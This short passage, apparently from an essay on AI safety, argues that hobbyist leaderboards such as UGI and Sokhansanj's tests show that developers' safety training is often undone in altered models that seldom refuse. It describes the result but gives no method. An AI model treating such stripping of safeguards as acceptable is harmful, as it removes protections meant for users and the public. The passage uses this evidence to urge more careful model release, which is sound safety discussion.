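Hobbyists have gathered evidence, mostly without meaning to, that a developer's safety training often doesn't last. Leaderboards such as UGI rank original models together with altered versions that seldom refuse, and Sokhansanj's tests support the same conclusion. This is one of the few safety claims that hobbyists' work tests on a large scale. The results don't show that an altered model's answers would help a criminal, but they are a reason for developers to be more careful about which models they release.
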